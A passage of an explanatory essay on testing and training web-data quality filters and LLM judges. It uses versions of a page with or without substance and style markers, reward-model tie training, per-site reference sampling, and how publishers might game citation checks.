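Three versions for coffee already exist. The careful answer has both substance and markers, the two-sentence answer about four mugs a day has only substance, and the hollow answer has only markers. The fourth could read "Coffee affects your hydration. Drink it in moderation." Suppose a scorer gave them these invented scores out of 5:

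| | With markers | Without markers |
|---|---|---|
| With substance | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Without substance | 3.1 | 1.3 |

Adding substance raises the score by 0.9 on the pages with markers and 1.1 on the pages without, an average of 1.0. Adding markers raises it by 1.6 or 1.8, an average of 1.7. This scorer responds more to markers than to substance, and with a pass mark of 3 it would keep the hollow answer and reject the useful two-sentence one. (A real test would average over hundreds of topics and several writers.)

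The careful answer may deserve a slightly higher score than the plain one, because a well-placed hedge shows readers how strong the evidence is. Hollow markers should earn no credit, so the two scores in the bottom row should be about equal.

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* tests the style half of this design on real web filters, but it doesn't test removing substance while keeping the style. Both halves are necessary because a scorer that gave every page a 3 would be unaffected by style markers but couldn't detect substance. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), which tests language models as judges of research ideas, found a similar case. One judge's scores hardly changed with style, but they hardly changed with substance either, apparently because they were all close together.

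The same work also describes a trained scorer that did better than judges used directly, mostly because it was more sensitive to substance. Its sensitivity to substance was 0.76, compared with 0.50 for the judges, while its style bias was only slightly lower, at 0.50 compared with 0.57. A warning in an annotator's prompt should also be tested for its effect on both measures.

### Training a filter on the same pages

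Pages that differ only in substance, or only in hollow markers, can also serve as training data. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used this idea for reward models, which score a language model's answers during preference training. Their reward model learns from pairs of answers. If it gives answer A the score *s(A)* and answer B the score *s(B)*, the implied probability that A is better is

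*P = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))*

When a pair differs in substance, for example because a language model has made one answer less accurate, training pushes *P* towards 1 for the better answer and the scores move apart. When the answers differ only in irrelevant ways, the pair counts as a tie, and training pushes *P* towards one-half, its value when the scores are equal. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, by up to 5.4%.

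Srivastava and colleagues made their main set of ties by attaching two answers to an unrelated question, so neither was useful. A web filter doesn't receive a question, so its builder would need different ties. She could label the hollow coffee answer equal to the version without markers, and label the careful answer better than a copy with the same hedges but no evidence. She should not label a page equal to a copy without its well-placed hedges, or the filter would learn to ignore those too.

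If one language model writes all the weakened pages, the filter may only learn to recognize that model's prose. To prevent this, the same model should rewrite both pages in each pair, and the final test should use pages from other writers. No one seems to have trained a web filter this way, so the gain for reward models justifies trying the method but not yet relying on it.

### Judging a site from a sample

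Checking every reference in a corpus may not be practical. *Edu-QuRating* scored 322 million rows of text in about 2,300 hours of GPU time, but its model only had to read the text. Reference lookups depend on outside databases, many of which limit requests. Kim and colleagues had to leave two tools out of their main results for reasons like this. They also warn that a checker can mistake a failed request for a missing record, so a database outage would make many real references look fabricated.

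A builder could check a sample from each site. Although most individual flags would be wrong, the overall rate can still be informative, because she can subtract the false alarms she expects:

*p = (q − f) / (r − f)*

Here *q* is the share of sampled references that the checker flags, and the other letters mean the same as before. If the checker flags 50 of 1,000 references, with *r* at 78% and *f* at 2%, about 3.9% of the site's references are fabricated. Sampling error alone puts the range at roughly 2% to 6%. The builder also has to know *f* for that kind of site, because a figure measured on medical papers would make the estimate too high for a site about parish records.

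A builder could also test hedging by taking 100 weakly supported claims and 100 well-supported ones from a site and comparing how often the site hedges each kind. Deciding which claims are weakly supported takes the most work, because a person or a capable model has to look at the evidence.

Judging a site by its reputation takes less work than checking each page, because one judgment covers thousands of pages. But a respected site can still have a bad section, as *Sports Illustrated* did, and a careful blogger whom nobody has written about would get no benefit. Sampling pages from each section would help with the first problem. For the second, the builder could avoid marking a site down just because it is unknown.

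### Labels and weights

A score can be kept as a label without being used to decide whether a page stays. *Edu-QuRating* does this with its scores for educational level, because a page for older children isn't better than one for younger children. The number of citations on a page could be a label for the same reason, and anyone who later needs well-referenced text could use it to select pages.

Labeling flagged pages instead of deleting them keeps them in the corpus, so a builder can correct the labels if a checker turns out to have flagged half of all obscure books. There is less reason to expect the labels to help a model learn better. In the experiment with web addresses described earlier, adding a quality score to each page made no noticeable difference.

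Instead of removing a doubtful page, a filter can lower its weight so that it appears less often in training. This doesn't make the checker more accurate. If 28% of flags are right, halving the weight of every flagged page halves both the harm from false alarms and the benefit from correct flags. Weights are more useful when the evidence varies in strength, since a page with one failed reference out of 20 could keep nearly all its weight while a page with 15 failures could lose most of it.

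### Careful pages that would fail

A builder can avoid penalizing experts who cite nothing by treating a page without citations as neutral and lowering a score only when there is good evidence that a citation is false. A publisher could then escape the check by deleting the fake references. That would be acceptable, because the page would no longer claim support it doesn't have.

Works that aren't online or indexed also cause unfair rejections. All eight errors that Xu and colleagues found by hand involved non-paper sources, works outside the field they were checking, or poorly indexed items. New research can be unfairly rejected too. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which presumably weren't in its training data.

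A reference checker needs an "unknown" verdict. Bibtex-updater returned no clear answer for about 14% of references. Its false-alarm rate was 5% when those were treated as genuine and 14% when they were treated as fabricated. Treating them as genuine is safer for scoring training data, because the dataset builder can't ask the writer for a copy of the cited source.

Scoring how a page is written could penalize people writing in a second language, but the evidence from *Style over Substance?* is fairly reassuring. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed 126 papers and showed no preference between native and non-native English under several neutral prompts. When told to give substantial weight to style, it favored the native version 4.3 times as often. A rubric for careful reasoning should therefore leave out polish. Leaving out hedging as well may not stop it from affecting scores, because the model still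 responded strongly to confident wording under every neutral prompt.

### What publishers would imitate next

The easiest way to pass a filter that checks whether references exist is to cite real works that have little to do with the claim. Language models with search can already do this. When Rao and colleagues let three models check their own links and replace the bad ones, the share of broken links fell from 5–16% to under 1%. The experiment didn't measure whether the new links supported the text. A publisher could use the same method to pass an existence check without reading anything.

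Support is harder to fake, because a publisher has to find a work that supports the page's claim, and that means doing much of the research honestly. But she could still cite the one small trial that favors her product and leave out five that don't, and each citation would pass. Catching the omission requires searching for the missing trials, which takes far more work than checking the cited ones.

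Builders can make imitation less rewarding by keeping some of their tests private and changing them from time to time. The four-version test suits this because new topics are easy to write and a publisher gains little from knowing the old ones. It can also show when a filter has stopped working. If markers on empty pages start raising scores again after an update, the builder can find out before filtering the next crawl.
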